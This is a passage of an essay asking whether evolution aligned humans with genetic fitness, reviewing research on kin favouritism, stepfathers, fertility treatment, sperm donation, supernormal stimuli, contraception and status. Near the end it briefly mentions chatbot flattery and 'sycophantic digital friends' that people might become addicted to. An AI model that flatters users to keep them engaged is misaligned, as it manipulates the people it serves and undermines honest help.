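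The times didn't fall in proportion to relatedness, and Hamilton's rule doesn't predict that they would. Someone following the rule exactly would stop when the pain of another second outweighed r times the value of that second's pay to the relative. Because the pain rises so steeply, that person would last much more than an eighth as long for a cousin as for themselves. The men's preference for cousins is harder to explain, though with 11 men it could easily be chance. A few pounds makes no difference to how many children anyone has, so the experiment can test whether relatedness matters to people, but not whether they give it the right weight.

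Relatedness seems to matter more when help requires a greater sacrifice. Research cited in *Altruism among siblings* (2009) found that people do more everyday favours for friends than for relatives, but say they would sooner give a kidney to a relative. *Investigating the detection of parent-child relationships in early childhood* cites a similar result for parents, who said they were more willing to go to jail or donate a kidney for their own child than for a niece, a nephew or a friend's child. These are answers to hypothetical questions, a weakness that Madsen and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid.

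### Wills and an imaginary lottery

Wills involve real money, usually a lot of it. In 1987 Smith, Kish and Crawford published a study of 1,000 wills from British Columbia. *Human Kin Investment as a Function of Genetic Relatedness and Lineage* (Webster, 2004) reports that in that study, relatives with a relatedness of ½ received 46.5% of the average estate and those with ¼ received 8.3%. Judge and Hrdy found the same general pattern in more than 1,500 inheritances from Sacramento between 1890 and 1984.

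But relatives in the direct line, who would mostly have been children, received 38.6% of the average Canadian estate, and siblings only 7.9%, even though full siblings are as closely related to us as our children are. Part of the difference may be that people who die old have more living children than living siblings. Fitness could explain some of the rest, because a seventy-year-old's sister won't have any more children and a daughter might.

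Webster's own study gives a reason to doubt that explanation. He asked 133 students to divide an imaginary lottery prize of between $10,000 and $1 million among their blood relatives. A close relative in the direct line, which for most students means a parent, got about 27% of the prize, compared with 18.5% for a sibling, even though the siblings had many more childbearing years ahead of them. A relative's age made no difference to the amount. Students may have expected their parents to share the money with the family. But custom and early attachment, which Webster also mentions as possible reasons for favouring the direct line, fit the students' choices better than expected reproduction does. When he examined 74 wills from 1954, he found no reliable overall effect of relatedness, though the sample was small.

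### Fathers and stepfathers

Stepfamilies allow a more direct comparison, because the same man may be raising children who carry his genes and children who don't. In *Paternal Care by Genetic Fathers and Stepfathers I*, Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster (1999) used interviews with men who had come to a motor vehicle office in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993. They grouped the children by whether the man was their genetic father and whether he was still with their mother.

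| | Own child, current partner | Own child, former partner | Stepchild, current partner | Stepchild, former partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended college | 61% | 43% | 39% | 13% |
| Got money from him for college, among those who went | 75% | 55% | 52% | 29% |
| His yearly spending, ages 0–17 | $2,570 | $1,888 | $1,861 | $156 |
| His yearly spending, ages 18–24 | $4,293 | $1,535 | $1,828 | $483 |
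| Hours a week with him, ages 5–12 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 16.2 | too few cases |

Men favoured their own children, but whether they were still with the child's mother mattered about as much as whether the child was genetically theirs. Compared with what they spent on a young child they had with their current partner, men spent 28% less on her child by another man and 27% less on their own child by a former partner. They also spent far more time with their current stepchildren than with their own children from past relationships. After adjusting for income, education and other differences, the spending gap between own children and stepchildren in the same household type shrank to $189 for those under 18, which was too small to distinguish reliably from chance with only 38 such stepchildren.

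Anderson and colleagues explain men's care for stepchildren as "relationship effort", meaning that a man who is good to a woman's children is more likely to keep her. If the couple then have children together, his care has raised his fitness. However, the researchers extend the idea to couples who are past having children, for whom the benefits are companionship and mutual help. The broader idea is a sensible account of marriage, but it no longer predicts that men will act in ways that spread their genes.

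The pattern was similar in South Africa. Anderson, Kaplan and colleagues (1999), in *Paternal Care by Genetic Fathers and Stepfathers II*, surveyed Xhosa students at a Cape Town high school and analysed the answers of 340 who lived with their mothers. Live-in stepfathers spent time with the student about 84 fewer times a year than live-in genetic fathers, but about 110 more times than genetic fathers who had never lived with the student. Live-in genetic fathers also spent about 380 rand (then $76) a year more on the student's schooling than live-in stepfathers. The students may not have counted some of the money that fathers passed to them through their mothers.

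Living together for a long time can narrow the gap. In American research described in PBS's *Who's the favorite*, stepchildren were as likely as genetic children to be in the will once their relationship with the stepparent had lasted more than seven to ten years. But Anderson and colleagues note that men who bond easily with other people's children are more likely to become stepfathers, so the average man may care less about unrelated children than stepfathers do.

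### Violence by stepfathers

The best-known claim about stepparents is that they kill children more often than genetic parents do. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson reported that stepfathers in England and Wales fatally assaulted young children at more than 100 times the rate of genetic fathers. They think selection favoured love for one's own children, which restrains a parent's anger, and that stepparents are more likely to lack this love. They don't argue that selection favoured killing stepchildren.

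The figure depends heavily on the estimated share of young children who lived with a stepfather. According to The Conversation's *The Cinderella effect*, written by researchers who dispute the claim, Daly and Wilson put that share at less than 1%, and almost as many stepfathers as genetic fathers killed young children between 1977 and 1990. If 1% of children suffer half the killings, their risk is 99 times that of other children, but if the true share were 4%, it would be 24 times.

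Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson (2019) repeated the study in *Child homicides by stepfathers*, using newer homicide records and three population surveys. They found that the excess risk was much smaller but still substantial for young stepchildren, and little or none for older stepchildren. Some of the killers counted as stepfathers had never lived with the child, which overstates the risk because they aren't included in the number of stepfamilies. In an earlier conference abstract, *Child Abuse By Stepparents*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and colleagues (2018) went further, attributing stepfathers' higher rates of violence to other factors, such as the father's age. Young men are more likely to kill a child whether or not it is theirs, and The Tribune reports that stepfathers are much younger on average.

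According to *Daly and colleagues have overestimated the magnitude of the "Cinderella effect"* (Nobes, 2023), Daly largely accepted the new analysis in a 2022 reply but did not acknowledge what it meant for the old figure. Other defenders of the high figure cite places with extreme counts. *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors' Progeny by Replacement Mates* cites fatal baby batterings in New South Wales from 1968 to 1981. The killers included 17 stepfathers and 11 men recorded as genetic fathers.

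Young stepchildren do seem to face some excess risk of being killed. Daly and Wilson (2001), in *An assessment of some proposed exceptions to the phenomenon of nepotistic discrimination*, rejected a claim that Sweden was an exception, and *Paternal Filicide in Sweden* (Temrin, 2024) also found disproportionately many stepchildren among the victims there. The killings also differ in kind. Weekes-Shackelford and Shackelford (2004) confirmed in American records that stepfathers who kill are more likely to beat the child to death, while genetic fathers are more likely to shoot or suffocate. In *Evolutionary psychological perspectives on filicide are applicable in modern-day Norway*, 31 of 35 genetic parents who had killed a child suffered from mental illness, and none of the stepparents did. Age alone seems unlikely to explain these differences, but it remains unclear how much of the risk comes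 from the missing genetic tie. Because almost no stepfathers kill anyone, the Albuquerque figures are a better guide to ordinary motives.

### How people recognise kin

Nobody can see another person's genes, so people who favour relatives must be responding to something else. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) proposed two cues for siblings: having seen one's own mother care for the other child as a newborn, and the number of years the two lived together while growing up. Only the older sibling can have the first cue, since the younger wasn't yet born when the older was a newborn.

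They tested this by asking more than 600 people how much they helped a particular sibling, how disgusting they found the thought of sex with them, and how wrong they thought incest was between other people's siblings. Among people asked about an older sibling, those who had lived with the sibling for longer helped more and were more averse to incest. Among people who had seen their mother with a younger sibling when that sibling was a baby, help and aversion were high however long the two had lived together.

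In 128 sibling pairs, older siblings who had seen their mother with the baby tended to help the younger sibling more. The correlation was 0.32, and still 0.22 after adjusting for how many years the pair had lived together. Years lived together had a correlation of 0.24 with helping, which fell to 0.04 after adjusting for having seen the mother with the baby. Even a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the differences in how much people help.

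Even when people believed that a stepsibling or adopted sibling wasn't genetically related to them, the number of years they had spent together predicted how much they helped that sibling and how averse they were to incest. Knowing whether they were related added little to the prediction.

Later results are less consistent. In *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, years spent with a sibling of the same sex affected disgust at incest, but years with a sibling of the other sex did not, the reverse of what Lieberman and colleagues found for moral judgments. The researchers had too little data to explain why. In *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues (2020) surveyed 196 people who had grown up with full siblings, half-siblings or stepsiblings. Closer relatedness went with better relations only among siblings who had lived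 apart. This supports the idea that living together matters, but it also suggests that siblings who lived apart were responding to something else, perhaps resemblance or being told who their relatives were.

These cues can produce behaviour that closely matches the theory. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* analysed a large population sample in which people had to choose which of two cases of inbreeding to avoid, and inclusive fitness theory predicted a large proportion of their choices. The cues can also mislead people, as they did the children who grew up together on kibbutzim, and such mistakes sometimes reduce fitness. Lieberman and colleagues cite studies of families who raised a girl alongside her future husband. These marriages produced fewer children and more often ended in divorce, although the couples knew they weren't related.

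Kin favouritism is therefore another proxy for inclusive fitness, though a very good one. When people saw a baby their mother was nursing, it was nearly always their brother or sister, so they could favour a relative by loving that baby, without knowing about genes.

### Kinship without genes

The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued in the 1970s that human kinship doesn't follow genetic relatedness. In some societies a man calls his father's brother's sons his brothers, and some societies count people with no genetic connection as kin. McNamara and Henrich (2016) describe a related view, that kinship rules direct help and resources by uniting some relatives and dividing others independently of genetics. Sahlins also objected that many languages have no words for fractions, so their speakers could hardly calculate that a cousin's relatedness is one eighth. Richard Dawkins replied that a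 snail grows a shell in a logarithmic spiral without knowing any logarithms. The research on cues supports Dawkins, since people can respond to a cue such as having lived with someone for ten years without calculating relatedness.

The objection about categories is more serious. Zulus classify relatives differently from the English, and the wall-sitting experiment found the same general pattern in both groups, so genetic closeness matters under more than one way of classifying kin. But Madsen and colleagues let participants list only biological kin, so they didn't test whether someone would hold the position as long for a cousin they call "brother", or for an unrelated member of the clan.

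Sahlins's examples included adoption in the Pacific islands, where parents often give children to other households. Joan Silk, another anthropologist, later found that the adopters there were usually close relatives, as inclusive fitness theory predicts. When strangers adopt, r is zero, so no benefit to the child can satisfy Hamilton's rule. If the adopters are infertile, they may lose little fitness, perhaps only the help they would have given to nieces and nephews. Yet they act as parents, often for decades, knowing that the child isn't genetically theirs, so their wish to raise a child doesn't depend on passing on genes.

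Parents also abandon or kill children who are genetically theirs. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has argued that a human mother's commitment to a newborn has always depended on her circumstances, including how much help she can expect, so these cases may not be evidence against evolved parental love. Suppose that during a famine a mother's three-year-old has an 80% chance of surviving if she gives up her newborn. If she keeps both, the older child has a 40% chance and the baby has a 30% chance. She can then expect 0.8 surviving children if she abandons the baby and 0.7 if she doesn't. On this account, abandonment should be most common where a baby's prospects are worst or where keeping it endangers other children. A mother who gives up a healthy baby she could easily have raised would still be a counterexample.

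### Loving children without counting them

Nearly all parents love their children, and many would die for them. This meets part of the motive standard, because the people parents care about most are usually the ones who carry their genes, and parents act for those children's sake, often giving up a great deal to do so.

Critics reply that parental love is a proxy for inclusive fitness. Adoption supports them, because adoptive parents love children who don't carry their genes. The kind of help that parents give also supports them. The men in Albuquerque spent more on college for their own children than for stepchildren, as inclusive fitness predicts. But college often delays childbearing, and fathers don't usually ask whether paying for it will give them more grandchildren or fewer.

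Loving one's children is also different from wanting more of them. A couple who adore their only daughter may decide against a second child so that they can send her to a better school and spend more time with her.

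## Is wanting genetically related children a way of wanting fitness?

Many people who could adopt or use a donor go to great trouble to have a genetically related child, even though adoptive parents can love their children as much as genetic parents do. If some of these people value the genetic tie for itself, they may want something close to fitness.

### What people go through for a genetic child

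The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to the womb, was born in 1978. *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025) reports an estimate that 13 to 17 million IVF babies had been born by 2024. About 900,000 more are born each year, or 0.7% of the world's births. In Australia, the share is one in 16.

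Many fertility patients persist despite poor odds. Lyne puts the chance of a birth from each treatment cycle at about 30% for a woman of 35, 15% at 40 and 10% at 42. If the odds stayed the same each time, a 42-year-old would have a 27% chance of at least one birth after three cycles. Using a younger woman's eggs would improve her chances considerably. Yet clinics use donor eggs or sperm in fewer than 10% of treatment cycles (Hendriks, Peeraer and colleagues, 2017, *The importance of genetic parenthood for infertile men and women*), partly because donors are scarce.

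The number of IVF babies is better evidence that people want children than that they want genetically related children. IVF also lets a woman experience pregnancy, and adoption can be slow, expensive or unavailable to a couple. Some patients rule out donors from the start. Others, interviewed for *A conceptual framework for patient-centered fertility treatment*, preferred to use their own eggs and sperm but would consider a donor's if that failed.

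Mitochondrial donation is a better test of whether the genetic tie itself matters. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in it can cause blindness or fatal heart disease. In the British procedure, doctors fertilise one of the mother's eggs and one from a donor, then remove the nuclear DNA from the donor's egg and replace it with the parents'. The child gets 37 genes from the donor and around 20,000 from its parents. *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reported eight births.

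These women could have used a donor's egg with its own nucleus. They could still have carried the pregnancy, their partner could still have been the genetic father, and they would have had no risk of passing on faulty mitochondria. The newer procedure gave them their own genetic tie to the child, but with some uncertainty. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* reports that only 8 of the 22 women treated became pregnant, and nobody yet knows how the children will fare as adults. So at least a few people will accept added risk solely to be genetically related to their child.

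Researchers are also trying to make eggs and sperm from other cells, which would allow some people who now need a donor to have genetic children. They have produced mouse pups from such eggs since 2016. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) reports that the company turned human blood cells into stem cells and then into early eggs, but has not yet grown the eggs to maturity. Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026) reports that a Pennsylvania team made early-stage sperm cells from human skin or blood cells. After the team transplanted these cells into mice, some began the cell division that leads to sperm, but none matured fully, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*. Companies are already interested in selling lab-made sperm, but Delange considers it too early to do so in *Male infertility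 and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (2026).

### What infertile patients say they want

Hendriks and colleagues sent questionnaires to both partners in 201 infertile couples who had just had their first appointment at one of two Belgian clinics. Of the 195 people who replied, 98% preferred a genetic child. Thirty per cent of the women and 42% of the men said they wanted only a child who was genetically their own.

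The researchers also asked why people wanted a genetic child, and scored each group of reasons from 0 to 10. The most important group, "to experience a natural process", scored 6.1 and included conceiving through sex and having a child who represents the couple's union. "To procreate my genes" scored 3.5, close to what the researchers counted as "slightly important". That score probably overstates the wish to spread genes, because the group also included wanting to recognise oneself in the child and wanting to know that one is fertile.

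Both men and women cared more about their partner's genetic tie to the child than about their own. This fits poorly with the idea that people want genetically related children as a way of wanting fitness, because a partner's genes add nothing to a person's own fitness. The partner's tie should matter only indirectly, for instance by making the partner more likely to stay and help. Hendriks and colleagues mention that possibility, and also that people may overestimate how much their partner cares. A woman who uses a donor's egg can still carry the child, which might explain the women's answers but not the men's.

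The preference for genetically related children seems to depend partly on what people expect non-genetic parenthood to be like. About half of those who answered thought they would need a genetic tie to fulfil at least one of their wishes about experiencing a child's love. If adoptive parents convinced them otherwise, some would presumably care less about the tie, which suggests that they want it for the sake of the love.

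*The relative importance of genetic parenthood* (2019) describes a harder test. Researchers asked 173 Dutch and Belgian patients with severe infertility to choose between imaginary treatments that differed in cost, safety, success rate and whether the child would be genetically theirs. The genetic tie had no reliable effect on their choices. The patients would have given it up for a saving of €3,500, a 3.6% lower risk to the child's health or an 18% higher pregnancy rate. (These figures must be rough, given how weak the effect was.)

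If the 18% means percentage points, the typical patient would find it hard to choose between a 20% chance of pregnancy with her own eggs and a 38% chance with a donor's. Someone who wanted only fitness would choose her own eggs at once, even if her chance were 1% and the donor's were 100%, because a child from the donor's egg would carry none of her genes by descent.

The two surveys are compatible, because nearly everyone can prefer a genetic child when they give up nothing to have one, and still forgo it for a modest gain in something else. The patients also differed. Those in the second survey had severe infertility and may already have been getting used to the idea of a donor. In the first survey, women who had reason to doubt that they could have a genetic child cared less about having one.

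People at fertility clinics also aren't typical of the general population. Hendriks and colleagues cite surveys in which 35% of the Swedish public and 78% of the Canadian public considered the genetic tie important. In *Fertility preservation decision making amongst Australian transgender and non-binary adults*, 34% of 244 participants considered it important. The figure was 71% among those who had stored eggs or sperm and 31% among those who hadn't, so a survey of people who seek treatment will overstate how much people in general care about a genetic tie.

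### What the wish is for

Philosophers have mostly asked whether the wish for a genetic child is justified, which has required them to work out what people hope to get from it. Tina Rulli considers eight reasons and argues that none of them, except possibly the wish to be pregnant, would outweigh a duty to adopt, if there is such a duty. The reasons include physical resemblance, similarity of mind, love, a kind of immortality and the genetic connection itself. Of these five, only the genetic connection is about genes for their own sake.

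David Velleman thinks people learn who they are partly by seeing their own traits in their genetic relatives, so he objects to creating children who will never know a genetic parent. Sally Haslanger, who has adopted children, replies that people can form a healthy identity in other ways, and that they feel the lack of genetic relatives so strongly partly because their culture treats the biological family as the natural one.

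Neil Levy and Mianna Lotz discuss infertile people who might want to clone themselves to have a genetic child. They argue that the genetic link has no real value of its own, and that catering to the belief that it does would do harm. They may be right about its value, but people can want things that have no value, so this argument doesn't show whether anybody wants genetic continuation for its own sake.

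Three imaginary children help to separate these wishes from a wish for fitness.

| What the person wants | An unrelated child who resembles them | A genetic child they will never meet | A clone they raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | Yes | They would never see it | Yes, more than usual |
| A family line | If the family accepts the child as an heir | If descent is enough without name or upbringing | Yes |
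| A child who combines both partners | No | Only if the partner is the other parent | No |
| Self-knowledge through relatives | Perhaps a little | No | Yes |
| Fitness | No | As good as any other child | Worth two ordinary children |

A clone would carry all of a person's genes, while an ordinary child carries half. Someone who wanted to spread their genes should therefore see an ordinary child as half of what they could have had. Few parents feel this way, and in Gallup's polls only about one in ten Americans finds human cloning morally acceptable. Many people object to cloning because of the danger to the child, but a couple who want a baby that resembles both of them wouldn't want a clone even if cloning were safe.

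Wanting to continue a family line is closer to wanting fitness. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell asks what else could have driven the old nobility, "with all their talk of bloodlines and legacies". But after a few centuries, an heir may have none of the founder's DNA. The expected share halves with each generation, and because children inherit DNA in large blocks, a descendant ten generations later has roughly an even chance of having none. A duke who learned that he had none of the founder's DNA would probably still consider himself the founder's heir. Nobles also had titles and land to pass on, and many cut younger sons out of the inheritance to keep an estate whole.

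The child one never meets is the most useful case, because many people face a real version of it. After IVF, couples often have frozen embryos left over, which they could give to another couple who would pay for the pregnancy and raise the child. In an American survey by Anne Lyerly and Ruth Faden, published in 2007, more patients were willing to give spare embryos to research than to another couple. Patients who refuse often say they couldn't bear a child of theirs growing up somewhere without them. The genetic tie clearly matters to these patients, and it leads them to have fewer descendants.

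*Single fathers' experiences of using egg donation and surrogacy* reports similar feelings. Some men chose a surrogate who was not the egg donor because they wanted it to be clear that the baby was theirs and not the surrogate's. For them, a genetic tie was partly a way to secure their relationship with the child.

### Why sperm banks have to pay

A sperm donor can have many genetic children without raising any of them. Suppose a man makes 40 two-hour visits to a sperm bank, and 15 children are born from his sperm. He has spent a little over five hours per child, which would be a very efficient use of time for someone who wanted fitness. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment* suggested that if humans were much more closely aligned with fitness, men might be "paying their life savings for the privilege of being a sperm donor".

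Sperm banks pay donors, often $100 or more per sample in the United States. In 2004 Canada made it a crime to buy sperm from donors, and it now imports most of its supply, largely from American banks that pay. The need for payment shows that few men want unseen offspring enough to donate for free. It doesn't prove that donors are indifferent to having offspring, because donating is tedious. Banks usually ask for regular visits for months, with two or three days of abstinence before each, and they reject most applicants.

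Sperm donors mostly say that they want the money, want to help people or both. Some also mention passing on their genes or finding out whether they are fertile. They have reason to emphasise the wish to help because it sounds better than the other motives, so what they would refuse to do may be more revealing. When the legal scholar Glenn Cohen and colleagues surveyed American donors, 29% said they would stop donating if the law required them to put their names on a register that their offspring could later consult. Being on the register wouldn't reduce the number of children a man has, but these men would rather have no more offspring through donation than have offspring who could find them.

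All this fits Sotala's point that sperm banks are too recent for men to have evolved a desire to use them. Men evolved to want sex, partners and the children they know, and a sperm bank offers none of these.

### Men with hundreds of children

A few men father very large numbers of children by donating sperm. In April 2023 a court in The Hague banned Jonathan Meijer, a Dutch musician, from donating to any more prospective parents, with a penalty of €100,000 for each breach. He had fathered at least 550 children through clinics and private arrangements in several countries. Dutch guidelines limited donors to 25. The court found that he had misled parents about the number. His lawyer said he had wanted to help people who couldn't otherwise have children.

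A wish to help doesn't fully explain what Meijer did. After his first hundred children, new parents would have been better off with a different donor, because their child would have had fewer unknown half-siblings and so less risk of falling in love with one by accident. Meijer hid the number and kept donating. He may have wanted offspring for their own sake, but he may also have enjoyed being chosen or setting a record. A man who wants many children only for the sake of the number still has very high fitness, but he doesn't need to care whether any of them has children.

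Fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm are harder to interpret. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre accepts that Donald Cline, an Indiana doctor with more than 90 children by his patients, mostly or probably counts as someone pursuing fitness. But Cline often needed a fresh sample at short notice, and his own was the easiest to get. Cannell remarks that some such men risked long prison sentences, but neither Cline nor Cecil Jacobson, a Virginia doctor convicted of fraud in 1992, could have expected DNA testing to expose him when he started. Jacobson was sentenced to five years, while Cline received a suspended sentence for lying to investigators, decades after the inseminations.

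Some of these men may consciously pursue fitness, as Cannell argues, but they are rare, as TekhneMakre points out. Even a thousand men with 500 children each would account for only about one in 8,000 of the babies born over thirty years. Meijer shows that a person can want an almost unlimited number of children, but the men who need to be paid are better evidence of what people usually want.

### Whether a partial value counts

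Perhaps most people value fitness, but only a little, and other things usually outweigh it. Sperm donation allows a rough check. Suppose a man valued spreading his genes at €3,500 per child, the amount for which the patients in *The relative importance of genetic parenthood* would have given up the genetic tie. The 15 children from the sperm bank would then be worth €52,500 to him, or more than €650 for each hour he spent there. He would not ask for $100 a sample, and if most healthy young men valued spreading their genes as much, most would at least have looked up the nearest sperm bank.

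The infertile patients' €3,500 must therefore reflect a different desire, to raise a child who is genetically theirs and often their partner's as well. Once they have one or two such children, most of them lose interest in having more, and many dislike the idea of having genetic children they don't know. Even a small but steady wish for fitness would make them value every further descendant.

A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment* asked whether an agent that wants something closely related to a goal will achieve much of that goal, and answered that it depends on the details. People who want a genetic child may go through years of treatment to have a first baby, but that wish gives them almost no reason to have a tenth. If enough people have the wish and act on it, the species will keep going, which is all Cannell requires. By the motive standard, the wish counts as alignment only for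 the first child or two. A man can consistently spend his savings on IVF and decline to donate to a sperm bank, because what he wants is to be somebody's father.

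## Do people pursue the cues of reproduction instead of reproduction?

People who want children also want sex, good food and the admiration of their friends, and for most of human history those desires helped them have children. Each desire responds to cues, which are things a person can see, taste or feel that used to go along with having surviving children. Some cues now appear without the children, so we can find out whether people were pursuing the cues or the children.

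### Giant eggs and beer bottles

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied animal behavior by building exaggerated versions of the things animals respond to. When he offered a nesting oystercatcher its own egg, a gull's larger egg and an enormous model egg, the bird tried to sit on the enormous one. The model egg was a supernormal stimulus, an artificial cue that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural object does. Herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head.

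The oystercatcher's preference for big eggs seems to have no sensible upper limit. Before Tinbergen's experiments, the birds didn't need one, because the size of the hen limited the size of the egg, and a bird that chose the biggest egg in the nest still chose an oystercatcher's.

Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, described an accidental supernormal stimulus. They saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles by a road in Western Australia. The glass was brown and shiny like a female's wing cases, and small bumps near the base reflected light in a similar way. The researchers put four more bottles on open ground, and two attracted males within half an hour. They saw six males mount bottles, including one that kept trying to mate while ants bit his genitals, and none left until somebody pulled him off.

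### What follows from a mistake like this

In *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, the economist Robin Hanson uses water to illustrate the logic. Our ancestors could have evolved to recognise water by its smell or by its feel. Because water always had both, nobody watching them drink could have told which they used. If they later came across a liquid that smelled like water but didn't feel like it, only those who went by smell would drink it.

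The same reasoning applies to motives. If an animal can tell that a cue no longer tracks fitness and follows it anyway, its motive was for the cue. The beetle's behavior is weaker evidence because it may simply have been fooled. A beetle that somehow wanted offspring but had poor eyesight would also mount bottles. People usually aren't fooled. Eli Tyre, a writer on AI risk, points out in a comment on his own post *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* that a man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile doesn't find her less attractive.

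Two male beetles with the same motive could lose very different amounts of fitness. One that spends a tenth of the mating season trying to mate with bottles might lose about a tenth of his matings, while one that lives beside a rubbish dump might lose them all.

### Puppies, pornography and processed food

In the 1940s the Austrian biologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a large head, big eyes and round cheeks make adults want to look after a baby. Glocker and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking in Adults* by altering photographs of infants. Students found the faces with exaggerated features cuter and felt more inclined to care for those babies. Puppies and kittens have some of the same features, and their owners feed and cuddle them knowing they aren't babies. So the wish to care for something small and round-faced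 isn't a wish for descendants. It's much less clear whether having pets leads people to have fewer descendants, since plenty of families have both a dog and children.

Pornography similarly arouses viewers even though they know the person on the screen isn't there. Male rhesus monkeys will give up fruit juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters. Pornography's effect on births depends on what the viewer would otherwise have done, and a man who would have been alone anyway loses no chance to reproduce.

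*Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (Hall et al., 2019) reports a controlled experiment on food. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks, eating ultra-processed meals for two weeks and unprocessed meals for the other two, in random order. Both diets offered the same amounts of energy, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much or as little as they liked. They ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while they lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed diet.

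This is good evidence that appetite doesn't match what the body needs when the food changes. It is weaker evidence for a supernormal stimulus, because the participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant. They ate the processed food faster, so its softness may have mattered more than its taste. Obesity also probably reduces fitness only modestly. It makes conception harder, but most of the deaths it causes come after people have had their children.

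### Contraception

People have tried to have sex without causing pregnancy for at least as long as they have been writing. Egyptian physicians recommended a pessary of crocodile dung around 1850 BC and, three centuries later, lint soaked in acacia, dates and honey. The second may have worked a little, because fermenting acacia produces an acid that slows sperm. Genesis describes a man practising withdrawal. Foragers without reliable contraception sometimes resorted to infanticide. Besides the Ayoreo, Sotala cites the Tapirapé of central Brazil, who allowed only three children per family.

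Low fertility doesn't require modern contraceptives. In France, women had more than five children on average in the mid-eighteenth century, about three and a half by 1850 and fewer than three by 1900. The pill didn't become legal there until 1967. French couples relied mainly on withdrawal, and in 1778 the writer Jean-Baptiste Moheau complained that people cheated nature even in the villages.

Withdrawal gives up some sexual pleasure to avoid having a child, which is hard to explain if people just pursue the pleasure without thinking about reproduction. The beetle that tries to mate with a bottle loses offspring because he is responding to something else, whereas the French couple were thinking about offspring and had decided against another. Their decision is stronger evidence against a wish for fitness than any supernormal stimulus could be, but it also means that they cared how many children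 they had.

Many couples use contraception to decide when to have children they want. In rural Gambia in the 1990s, the anthropologist Caroline Bledsoe and her colleagues found women taking modern contraceptives after a miscarriage or a stillbirth so that they could recover their strength and have more children. This can be good for fitness, since babies conceived very soon after a previous birth are more likely to die. A woman in a rich country who takes the pill from 20 to 28 and then has the two children she always planned has mostly changed the dates. (She has also taken a risk, because some people who wait find that they can no longer conceive.)

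Contraceptive use alone is therefore weak evidence of misalignment. Better evidence is that healthy couples who could support a third or fourth child often use contraception to avoid ever having one.

### More than a sex drive

Sotala argues that a sex drive alone could not have been enough for reproduction, because a newborn dies within days unless someone wants to keep it alive. Selection must also have favoured the desires to have children and to look after them. He cites a 2022 survey in which about 22% of adults neither had children nor wanted any, and most of the rest were parents or hoped to be.

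One of his commenters accepted that people have all three desires but still thought the argument from evolution held, because together these desires now lead to fewer children than they did among foragers. People who want children can easily be satisfied with two.

The sex drive still matters on its own. Bearak and colleagues (2020) estimated that 48% of the world's pregnancies between 2015 and 2019 were unintended and that 61% of those ended in abortion. So perhaps a quarter of all births began as unintended pregnancies, and anything that prevents such pregnancies can lower the birth rate without changing how many children people want.

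### Did evolution align people to status?

Tyre thinks people still pursue status, a proxy for reproduction, very effectively. In his 2024 post, he observes that the markers of status vary enormously, from money to military success to academic citations, yet people reliably learn what counts as prestigious around them and may spend decades on a career that no forager could have imagined. Condoms let people enjoy sex without conceiving, but he thinks the drive for status still leads people to gain status.

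One difficulty is that selection favoured people who sought status only because it brought them food, allies, partners and surviving children. A professor who gives up having a third child to win a prestigious post gains the cue, status, but has fewer children. By Tyre's test, the sex drive is also a success, since people still want sex and still have it.

Tyre himself worried that he had chosen status as the target only after seeing what humans pursue. One commenter argued that "human status" may just be our name for whatever humans turned out to seek. This commenter had learned that being groomed is a mark of status in some primates, but felt no urge to be groomed. Another noted that we can check whether people are aiming at fitness, but nobody has defined status precisely enough to do the same for it.

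Tyre later called the post badly written and made a narrower claim. He agrees that evolution didn't align humans with fitness, but disputes an argument he had sometimes heard, that it couldn't have because selection can only make people want things close to the senses, such as sweetness or smooth skin. People also want status, which is more abstract, and they seek it even on internet forums where they never see one another's faces. If selection could produce a desire for something so abstract, abstractness alone can't explain why people don't want fitness.

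This is a better argument, though Byrnes has a plausible answer to it. He thinks the brain rewards the feeling that other people like or admire us, and that we come to want particular things through ordinary learning. A boy can want to sit with the popular children and also want to be a film star without having any concept that connects the two. The same mechanism wouldn't work for inclusive fitness, because no feeling goes with it and the final total isn't known until after death.

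The two accounts imply different reactions to flattery from a chatbot. Someone who wants status itself should care little for it, because a chatbot's admiration can't raise anyone's standing, but someone who wants to feel admired might find it very satisfying. Byrnes mentions that people might become addicted to "sycophantic digital friends".

Hanson has a theory of how the pursuit of status could reduce births. He suggests that humans evolved to judge their rank in the wider community by their absolute wealth, which worked while average wealth hardly changed. Nearly everyone in rich countries is now wealthy by past standards, so in his account they feel like minor nobility and delay having children to climb higher. He later conceded that the theory requires people who reach the top to start having large families, so whatever prompted ancient kings to have them must be missing today. The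 theory remains an ingenious guess because he offers no direct test of its assumption about wealth.

### Phones and games

From June 2007 to February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on AT&T's network. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) compared 914 counties where that network covered more than 90% of people with 1,399 where it covered less than 10%. Between 2007 and 2011, teenage births fell by 26% in the high-coverage counties and 14% in the low-coverage ones.

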